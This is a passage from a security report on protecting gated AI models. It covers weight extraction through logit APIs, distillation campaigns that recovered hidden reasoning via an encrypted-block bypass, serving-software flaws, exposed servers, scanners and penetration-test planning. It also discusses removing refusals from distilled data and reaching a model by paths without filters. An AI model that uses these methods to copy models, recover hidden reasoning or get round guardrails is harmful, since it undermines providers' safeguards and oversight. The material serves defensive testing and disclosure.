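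None of this scales to a large language model. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that the attacker must know the target's architecture to write down the equations. A language model also has billions of unknowns, connected in more complicated ways. Some biological tools may be more exposed. A developer can build a predictor by adding one small private layer, similar to the linear probe that Wei and colleagues fitted to Evo 2, to a public protein or DNA model. A user who runs the public model on their own computer then has to solve only for the private layer. The developer of a gated tool like this should probably return a rounded score or a category.

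### One layer of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models. Their attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the way such a model chooses its next token.

The model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. Its final layer, a grid of weights, then expands this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. For example, Meta's LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

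If a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of two, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane, whatever the prompts. In a real model with hidden dimension h, the score lists likewise fill a space of at most h dimensions. Once someone has collected enough complete lists to span that space, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. On Pythia 1.4B, a model with public weights, the number of lists that were not combinations of others stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension.

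That number describes part of the architecture and gives a rough indication of the whole model's size. The same lists also determine the final layer, up to a mathematical transformation that an attacker can't work out from the answers.

Commercial interfaces returned only partial lists of token probabilities. OpenAI's gave probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Both features had legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues combined them to reconstruct the remaining probabilities. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

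| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack recovered only the final layer of each model. In a model the size of LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the remaining weights and no immediate practical use for the final layer. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, so the attack did not affect the guardrails.

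OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The researchers had suggested several remedies, including removing score adjustment, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for log probabilities. Refusing these combined requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not prevent it, because score adjustment alone leaks the same information more slowly.

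### Training an imitation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone who wants to copy another company's model can do the same by sending it many prompts and training a student on the replies. The text of the replies is enough, so the copier doesn't need token probabilities or knowledge of the teacher's architecture.

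The result is an inexact copy, which is enough for someone who wants a tool for attacking networks. Researchers distinguish a stolen model's fidelity, which means it gives the same output as the original on every input, from its accuracy, which means it is as good as the original at some task, and this attacker only needs accuracy.

People who copy models especially want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes while working towards an answer. These steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out, so they make good training material. OpenAI hides the exact steps from users and shows them a summary.

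Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade answers and write new exercises for the student model to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student model can learn from such grades by trial and error.

### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

In its February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought much of their access from resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers'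 requests. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model.

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a smaller but more technical campaign that began in the first week of July. The company says the operators were after its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the post's figures: 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity across more than 15,000 users, all of which OpenAI had stopped by 28 July.

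Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI gives the customer's software the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with later requests so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. A model in a different conversation would sometimes accept such a block and reveal its contents, so the operators did not have to break the encryption. Independent researchers found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged their report. The article also cites a September 2026 Anthropic report that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic within ten days.

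| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies against Claude, disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Moonshot against Claude, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, over two days in July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the accusations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic gave more detail, saying that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot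 staff, but it did not publish the records. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

The US government has sided with the American companies. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

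The evidence that large, coordinated querying took place is fairly strong, since several providers reported it and outside researchers confirmed that the flaws were real. The evidence is weaker on who was behind it, and weakest on what they gained.

### How much ability an imitation gains

The three US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Both claims are hard to check from outside, because similar answers from two models do not prove that one was trained on the other's answers.

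Imitation seems to be only part of the explanation, because a company needs plenty of skill of its own to learn from another company's model this way. The student model must already be capable before it can learn much from a better one, and Anthropic itself says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. In a letter to Congress quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI describes Chinese developers combining generated data with large-scale data cleaning and further training on preferences.

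The volumes also vary widely. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were, but if each contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens. That is about as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried, with limited success, to restore filtered biological knowledge to a small language model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, which could plausibly teach a student model much more.

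OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes an experiment in which the company trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work. Some copies were trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and others only on what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after a first round of training on coding and defensive security tasks. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the scores came from cybersecurity benchmarks.

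OpenAI takes this as a sign that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The results support that for an attacker with a lot of computing power. For anyone else, they suggest that training on the material every customer can see works about as well. The experiment compares two distilled students only with each other, so it shows what the hidden reasoning adds but not how much either student gained from the teacher overall.

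### Whether the copy keeps the guardrails

The copy does not include the guardrails that the provider runs around the teacher. It learns the teacher's trained refusals only if its training data includes them, and the copier can delete every reply in which the teacher declined to help. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Its reasoning is sound, although it gives no measurements.

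The copier may add other restrictions. Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude to write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A distilled model can therefore be heavily restricted on some subjects and still help with a cyberattack.

The teacher's filters limit what the student sees. If a filter blocks every working attack on a piece of software, the student has no such attacks to learn from. But OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive work may also learn skills useful to an attacker. Coding was among the main targets of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. Biology may be different where the danger lies in particular facts, because harmless answers are less likely to contain them.

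Gating makes distillation much harder to hide. A customer in Anthropic's most restricted cyber tier may have at most 25 users, so each would have to send 640,000 exchanges to reach 16 million, which any competent monitoring team would notice. However, the public Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with the gated Mythos 5.2, so a copier who wants the coding skill has little reason to use the gated product. A provider that monitors only the gated endpoint for extraction would miss copying through the public one.

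### What a security test can check

Testers can find out how much information the interface reveals and how large an extraction campaign could grow before someone noticed. They need the provider's permission, accounts opened for the test, and harmless prompts.

Testers can begin by listing what each endpoint returns. Old versions of an interface and copies hosted by partners may still offer token probabilities, score adjustments or overly precise confidence values that the main version no longer offers. If no approved customer needs a feature, the provider should switch it off. If the interface returns encrypted reasoning, the testers should check that the service rejects it when it arrives from another account, conversation or model. OpenAI closed one such path in its own service, and according to Tom's Hardware its next step is to make sure that partner-hosted versions have the same protection.

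OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to them. The attackers' average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, about 8,600 of the 16,000 requests made on 24 and 25 July would have succeeded against the older model and 32 against the newer one. The campaign behind those requests may have used different methods, and OpenAI has not said how often it succeeded.

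Most interfaces have rate limits that cap the number of requests per account, but the July campaign averaged about four per user over two days, too few for any sensible cap to block. A tester can divide a large job among several accounts that share a payment method or network, keep each one below its limit, and check whether the provider counts their requests together. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly through identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest also watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. However, Carlini and colleagues note that a provider can link accounts only by pooling records of everyone's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

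Weak sign-up checks make it easy to open linked accounts. Anthropic says that copiers most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all of them. Gated cyber models are meant for security researchers, so a test should include applications from invented organisations, with the provider's agreement, to see how many are approved. It should also check whether someone whose account has been closed can get another.

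The most realistic test is a simulated campaign that the monitoring team doesn't know about. The testers record how many answers they collect before an alarm goes off, how long the provider takes to act, and whether it finds the other accounts after closing the first. The exercise should include a slow campaign, because OpenAI's attackers kept their volume low for about three weeks before the spikes in late July. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that it often bans distillers within two hours, and that early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data they harvest by 90–99%. A simulated campaign would be a good way to check such claims, since outside evidence is scarce. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and found that researchers had tested defences on production services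 at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks.

Detection can also raise false alarms, because a bank scanning all its software for flaws may send thousands of similar requests in a few hours, much as a distiller does. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. With a gated security model, this could do harm, since a wrongly flagged defender might receive a subtly wrong account of a flaw in a power grid. Before a provider adopts the measure, its testers should run legitimate heavy workloads and count how many get altered answers.

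### Why no patch closes the channel

Providers could fix the flaws in token probabilities and encrypted reasoning because customers can do without the features that leaked. They can't prevent distillation this way because it uses the answers themselves as training material. An answer detailed enough to help an engineer repair a program is also detailed enough to train a student model. A provider could make its answers shorter, slower or vaguer, but legitimate users would lose as much as the copier.

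Defences can still make copying harder. Every fraudulent account costs money, every ban interrupts the supply of data, and a copier with a few thousand answers learns much less than one with millions. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, so copiers evidently still find it worthwhile to open more.

Copiers get some of their data from other people's accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Rate limits and alarms at the endpoint would not catch this, because each query came from a real customer with a real purpose. Logs from a gated model would be especially valuable because they contain answers produced under relaxed filters. If large customers start keeping these logs in their own cloud storage, as Anthropic plans to allow,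 that storage will need testing too.

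## Weak points in serving software, and what automated scanners find

An attacker can copy a model through its interface by using the service as the provider built it. To get unfiltered access or the weights themselves, the attacker has to find a mistake in the serving software or in how an operator configured it.

Each publicly known flaw normally gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. Much of the evidence comes from security firms that sell products for detecting these flaws, so they have a reason to overstate the danger. In the main cases, though, the software's maintainers accepted the findings and issued fixes.

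### Management interfaces without a login

TorchServe is an open-source inference server for models built with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. It has one interface for sending requests to a model and another for management. Before version 0.11.1, neither required a password or token by default. According to its documentation, TorchServe prevented unauthorised access by accepting connections only from the machine it ran on.

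In 2023, Oligo Security's *ShellTorch* reported that this was wrong for the management interface, which was open to anyone who could reach the server over a network. The server would also accept a model from any internet domain without checking it. An intruder could access proprietary models, insert malicious ones, change a model's results or take over the whole server. Oligo Security found thousands of vulnerable servers on the public internet, some at Fortune 500 companies.

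This would give an attacker access to a gated model's weights. Some operators also run a filter as a second model on the same server, and anyone who can load models there could replace it.

Official advice differed on whether updating was enough. AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) told customers that version 0.8.2 resolved the problem. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* said that it did not and that administrators had to change their settings. Advice from HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, helps explain the difference. The new version displayed a warning about unsafe model downloads, but a server running it could still be exposed unless operators restricted the management interface to the machine itself and listed the sites from which the server could fetch models.

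A year later, after a report from the consulting firm Kroll, AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) confirmed a similar problem. Versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 could open two more ports (numbered channels on which a server accepts connections) to every network the machine was connected to. Version 0.11.0 closed those ports. Version 0.11.1, released in July 2024, required a token by default and stopped loading models from remote addresses unless the operator had approved them.

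Kroll notes that inference servers very commonly have no login of their own, because checking credentials takes time and a model has to answer quickly. Kroll is reluctant to call the missing login a vulnerability, since the developers designed the software that way. But without a login, one mistaken firewall rule could expose a gated model to unfiltered access. Kroll recommends separate tokens for inference and management, and suggests an automatic test that raises an alarm if either interface becomes reachable from outside.

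### Unsafe loading of files and messages

Much AI software is written in Python, which has a standard format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and Python may run them while loading the file. Many model files use this format, which is why Kroll compares loading a model from an outside source to running an unknown program. Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights without instructions.

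The same mistake can occur when servers decode messages. A large model often runs on several machines that exchange data. In 2024 Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its models, accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, and decoded them with pickle. Anyone who could send it these messages could run their own code on the server. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other companies' inference software. Some of the similarity came from developers copying files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular open-source inference server, begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another popular open-source inference server.

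| Software | Response to Oligo's findings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a format that holds only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with a format that holds only data | June 2025 |
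| SGLang | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published | None given |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research software) | No fix when Oligo published | None given |

In its report, Oligo lists the theft of model data and secrets among the possible results. It doesn't specifically mention filter settings, but code running on a server can usually change whatever is stored there.

A well-configured firewall should block access to these channels from outside the provider's network, but Oligo found thousands of message channels of this type on the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. An intruder who already has access to another machine inside the network could also use the flaw.

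### Flaws in inference servers

A server that loads only trusted files can still have bugs in how it processes requests from strangers. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes several flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, that someone without an account could potentially combine to take over the server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and a feature for sharing memory with users did not check that the area a user named was their own.

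Wiz says that the intruder could then steal models, read customers' data, change the model's answers and attack other systems. If the input and output filters ran on the same server, the intruder could presumably alter those too. Filters on a separate gateway would stay intact, but the intruder would already have bypassed them. Zhou and colleagues explain that the software that runs a hosted model processes requests from several customers together. Other customers would therefore also be at risk.

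Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, 81 days later, on 4 August. Wiz calls the chain critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the main flaw on its own as high, at 8.1. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) likewise says that an attacker must combine a memory flaw in Triton with others to run code with full administrative rights. An operator who ranks flaws one at a time can easily underestimate such combinations.

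Researchers found more flaws of this kind in 2026:

- In February, the CVE catalogue added a flaw in vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. A scanner's entry for it, *vLLM 0.8.3 - 0.14.0 - Information Disclosure*, classes it as a leak of information, but one of the analyses it links to describes it as a way to run code remotely.
- In August, NVIDIA issued another round of security fixes that included Triton, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).
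- In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that servers can reuse them. If the operator had made one of its components reachable from other machines, an attacker could run code there without logging in. No fix existed at the time.
- In November, the security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives its score as 9.8 and says that an attacker could crash a server or run code on it without logging in. The developers had released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure.

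The last two flaws are in components that many installations don't need to expose. The llama.cpp flaw is in an optional part that spreads a model's work across several machines, so it didn't put operators at risk if they never switched that part on. Until LMCache had a patch, the best defence was to keep the affected component off any address that other machines could reach.

### Escape from a container

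A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Cloud companies use containers to let several customers share one expensive server. To connect a container to the host machine's graphics processors, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs some steps on the host with full privileges.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how one of those steps accepted settings from the container itself, so a customer who wrote those settings could make the host run their code. NVIDIA confirmed in its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that an attacker could run arbitrary code with elevated permissions. On a shared machine, a malicious customer could then read or alter every other customer's models and data, so both the weights and any filters running there were exposed. The flaw scored 9.0 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA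 fixed it in July 2025 with version 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't update immediately could switch off the faulty step.

To use this flaw, an attacker must be able to run their own container on the host. A customer of a cloud service that rents out shared graphics processors can do this easily. A provider that runs only its own software on its own machines is much safer, though Wiz warns that attackers might also tamper with a store of container images or trick a developer into running a malicious one. The developer of a small biological tool is more likely than a large AI company to use a shared cloud server.

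Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. The company concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and advises separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Confidential computing would add another barrier where a provider uses it.

### Servers left open to the internet

Intruders often don't need a flaw, because the operator has left the server open. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, comes without a login. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but its standard setup for Docker, a container system, makes it listen on every network. Many tutorials tell users to do the same so that they can reach the model from another computer. Unless a firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can then use, add, copy or delete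 models.

A software bug makes such a server more dangerous. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 in versions before 0.17.1. Ollama didn't check the size stated in an uploaded model file against the file's actual size, so an attacker could make it read memory beyond the end of the file. This could expose API keys, other users' conversations, and system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. Operators sometimes put restrictions in these prompts, so the flaw could reveal those guardrails. The article doesn't list changing the prompts or stealing the weights among the effects. It recommends updating Ollama, using a firewall, and putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting.

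Several organisations have counted AI servers reachable from the internet. Censys (2026), which continuously maps the internet, reported that the number had grown by 63% in nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the underlying figures. Censys also worked with the security firm SentinelOne on SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which covers only Ollama. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for Ollama servers daily for a year. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN.

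| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, from Censys | Addresses running AI software | 164,088 in October 2025, 267,915 in July 2026 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama servers seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama servers, February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 over the year, 16,059 on the last day |
| Paganini, from Mysterium VPN | AI endpoints, reported September 2026 | 36,769, of which 2% had a login |

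The totals differ so much partly because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues found more than nine times as many addresses over the year as on the last day, because servers come and go and may change address. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. A total collected over months is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers are open at any moment. The daily number grew by 53% over the year, which is consistent with Censys's view that the problem is growing. Some of the servers may also be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

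Attackers look for these servers too. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that sent harmless test questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find models that answer without a login. One researcher suspects that brokers want a list of these models to sell access to them. The Hacker News (2026) describes a criminal service that sells access to Ollama and vLLM servers in this way.

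Most of these servers run models that anyone can download, so there are no secret weights to steal. The counts are also weak evidence about the companies that serve the leading gated models, because those companies are unlikely to use Ollama. They are more relevant to a laboratory that has received the full version of a restricted biological tool and wants to share it among its staff. The laboratory could easily make the same mistake, and vetting its scientists would not prevent it.

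An approved customer can also expose a gated model without having its weights. Intruder, which sells a scanner, examined a million AI services for The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) and found chatbots that anyone could use, some of which revealed their operators' API keys. If a customer connected such a chatbot to a gated model, strangers could query the model through the customer's account.

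### How scanners find these weaknesses

Scanners look for these problems in several ways, and most commercial products combine more than one.

**Finding hosts.** A scanner first has to find machines. It can try every address in a range and note which ports respond, or look up names in public records. Intruder used public logs of websites' encryption certificates to find about two million machines. An open port doesn't show what service is using it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) concludes that a scanner needs evidence from both the application and the model to confirm that a language model is exposed. Xu and colleagues first checked that each server gave a valid Ollama response, then queried it for which models it had and which version it was running.

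**Matching versions.** The scanner compares the version of each program with a catalogue of known flaws. If Ollama reports version 0.1.33, the scanner can flag a flaw fixed in 0.1.34. This works well for Ollama because its developers don't issue separate patches for old versions. With other software, a supplier may repair an old version without changing its main number, and the scanner then raises a false alarm. A scanner that can log in to the machine and read the list of installed software is more reliable. Scanners need this access to find some flaws, such as those in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which is usually invisible from the network.

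**Checking cloud and container settings.** A scanner with read access to the provider's cloud account can look for storage open to the public, firewall rules that let anyone reach a management port, and containers with more privileges than they need. It can flag an open interface even in software that is fully up to date. It might also find that too many employees can read the storage that holds the weights.

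**Inspecting code, dependencies and model files.** Some scanners search a program's source code for dangerous patterns, such as decoding network messages with pickle. Others check the list of outside libraries the program uses. This kind of check could have found one of the 2023 TorchServe flaws, which was in SnakeYAML, a library TorchServe depended on. It tends to miss copied code, because a developer who pastes in a file from another project doesn't add that project to the list. The flaw Oligo found could therefore spread without appearing in anyone's list of dependencies. Scanners for model files look for instructions hidden in a pickle file without running them.

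A scanner can probe an interface by sending a harmless request and examining the reply. The scanner catalogue entry *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API - Unauthenticated Exposure* describes a check for a vLLM server that answers without a login. The check has no CVE number because it looks for an unsafe setting, which a version check would miss. Oligo's free program likewise tests whether a TorchServe installation is vulnerable to the 2023 flaws.

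The table shows which scans would be likely to catch each kind of weakness.

| Kind of scan | Open management interface | Unsafe loading | Flaw in an inference server | Container escape | Server open to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hosts | Finds the open port | No | No | No | Yes |
| Matching versions | Only if the catalogue lists that version | Known cases | Known cases | Known cases, with a login to the host | No |
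| Cloud and container settings | Yes | No | No | Can flag shared hosts and excess privileges | Yes, in accounts it can read |
| Code, dependencies and model files | Sometimes | Yes | Some coding errors and flawed libraries | Rarely | No |
| Probing interfaces | Yes | Rarely | Some known cases | No | Yes |

Somebody still has to fix the flaws a scanner reports. Xu and colleagues followed servers running versions older than the fixes for five Ollama flaws. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had updated. The overall share of vulnerable servers still fell for several of the flaws. For one, it fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. A provider that often replaces its machines should therefore track individual machines as well as the overall percentage, or it may mistake turnover for patching.

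### Scanners that test a model's answers

Some tools called scanners test a model's guardrails instead of its serving software. garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA, sends a model many prompts, including known jailbreaks, and checks whether the answers contain anything the model should have refused to give. It doesn't look for missing patches or open management ports.

"Scan" is as ambiguous as "red teaming", so a provider that says it scans its models for vulnerabilities may have run only this kind of test. Much academic research is about models' behaviour, which is the main concern of 44.2% of the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed.

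A tool like garak can still help with infrastructure testing. If testers find a second path to the model, they can use it to send the same prompts through both paths. If the second path lets through prompts that the normal one blocks, it probably lacks some of the filters.

### What scanners miss

A version check can't find a flaw that nobody has discovered. Scanners also had no public entry to match for the Triton flaws until 81 days after Wiz reported them to NVIDIA. Some known flaws never get a CVE number. Oligo calls these "shadow vulnerabilities", because they remain in software that is in use without appearing in the catalogue, and gives SGLang's incomplete fixes as an example. Code scanners and probes can sometimes find an unlisted flaw if it resembles earlier ones, but they are much worse at noticing that several minor flaws are dangerous together. For example, a scan report might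 give a low rating, or none, to an error message that reveals an internal name.

Scanners also miss machines that are not on their list of targets. A provider normally gives its scanner a list of addresses and cloud accounts, and an engineer who rents a server elsewhere for a quick experiment may not add it. If the engineer copies the weights there, they could be left unprotected while scans of the official servers find no problems. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network behind nearly a fifth of the open Ollama servers it found, which shows how hard it can be to trace a forgotten server to its owner.

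Scans also miss servers because of timing and addressing. A weekly scan has about one chance in seven of catching a server that is up for a single day. Xu and colleagues searched all of IPv4, the older system of about four billion internet addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try them all, so a scanner will probably miss a server there unless its operator already knows roughly where to look.

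Authorisation errors are harder still for a scanner to detect. Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorisation decides what that user may do. Suppose that a provider offers a public model and a gated one through the same interface. The gateway checks that each credential is genuine, but because of a programming mistake it never checks whether the owner has approval for the gated model. A scanner then tests the gated endpoint with three requests:

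| Sender of the request | Correct response | Actual response | Scanner's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no credential | Refusal | Refusal | Login required, no problem |
| An approved user | Answer | Answer | Valid response, no problem |
| A customer approved only for the public model | Refusal | Answer | Valid response, no problem |

The third request is a serious breach, since any customer of the public model can use the gated one without vetting. Yet the server passes every check the scanner runs, because it has the latest software, requires a login and returns a well-formed answer. The scanner reports no problem because it has no record that the server should refuse this customer.

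Some scanners can compare what different accounts can do, but a person still has to supply the accounts and the access rules. For a gated model, these rules may depend on the customer's tier, the employee's role and the country they are in, and may be spread across contracts and several companies' systems. Penetration testers therefore often start by writing down who should be able to do what, then test each combination.

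## How a penetration test of a gated endpoint is carried out

Penetration testers try to break in, so they can find the authorisation errors and combinations of minor flaws that scanners miss. Testing a gated endpoint is much like testing a bank's website, except that the targets are unusual and the testers must be more careful about what they touch.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual description of the process. It divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers agree on goals and rules but do not yet test the systems. During discovery, they identify the machines and programs, and in the attack phase they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful attack usually reveals more machines, so the testers go back to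 discovery. They keep written logs throughout and produce a final report.

The NIST guide (SP 800-115) is too old to cover modern AI systems, so testers combine it with newer ones. Several come from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its Web Security Testing Guide covers websites, its API Security Top 10 lists serious risks in interfaces, and its AI Testing Guide has separate parts for applications, models, infrastructure and data. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists extracting a model through its interface separately from stealing its weights by breaking into computers, so testers can use it to check that they have covered both.

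### Goal and scope

Suppose a company serves a gated model for finding software flaws and hires four outside testers for four weeks. The contract should state what counts as a breach. If it only asks for a test of "our AI platform", the testers could fulfil it by spending the month on jailbreaks. YesWeHack, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, treats testing the stack around a model and testing its guardrails as separate jobs, each with its own rules.

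Most intruders would want one of three things from a gated model, and each makes a clear goal for a test:

- to get an answer from the restricted model without approval, or through a path that has no filters
- to read or change the filters' settings
- to read the weights

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a reference work on AI security, has an entry for the last of these under the name "direct runtime model theft".

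OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers study the system and its likely attackers once they have settled the objectives and scope. For a gated model, they need to know who hosts each version and which outside firms have accounts.

The scope lists the systems the testers may attack. The company can freely include its own gateway and servers, but other firms own part of the serving stack. Scarfone and colleagues say that the owner of an outside network must usually consent in writing, and that a similar problem arises when several organisations share a machine.

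Many tests exclude the cloud host. The security firm Anvil Secure, for example, tests a customer's own software and model configuration but not the infrastructure that the cloud provider manages (Damiris, 2026, *How We Test AI*). This is reasonable for most customers, but when a gated model runs on a cloud partner's machines, it could mean that nobody hired by the model's developer has tested the servers that hold the weights. The developer can ask the host to share its own test results or to take part in a joint test of the boundary between their systems. If the host declines both, the test report should list the machines that remain untested.

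The test can cover a contractor's access even if the contractor refuses to let strangers attack its office network. The company can create a new account with the same permissions as the contractor's and give it to the testers. It can also create a fictitious customer so that the test doesn't touch a real one. The scope also needs a list of systems the testers must leave alone, identified by address and preferably by name as well.

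### What the testers know at the start

The company also has to decide how much to tell the testers. Besides an assumed-breach test, the main choices are a black-box test, in which they get little more than the service's public address, and an informed test, in which they get diagrams, source code and working accounts.

| Kind of test | What the testers start with | What four weeks can reveal | What it will probably miss |
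|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public address | What an outsider can find and reach, including servers the company forgot | Everything behind the first barrier that holds |
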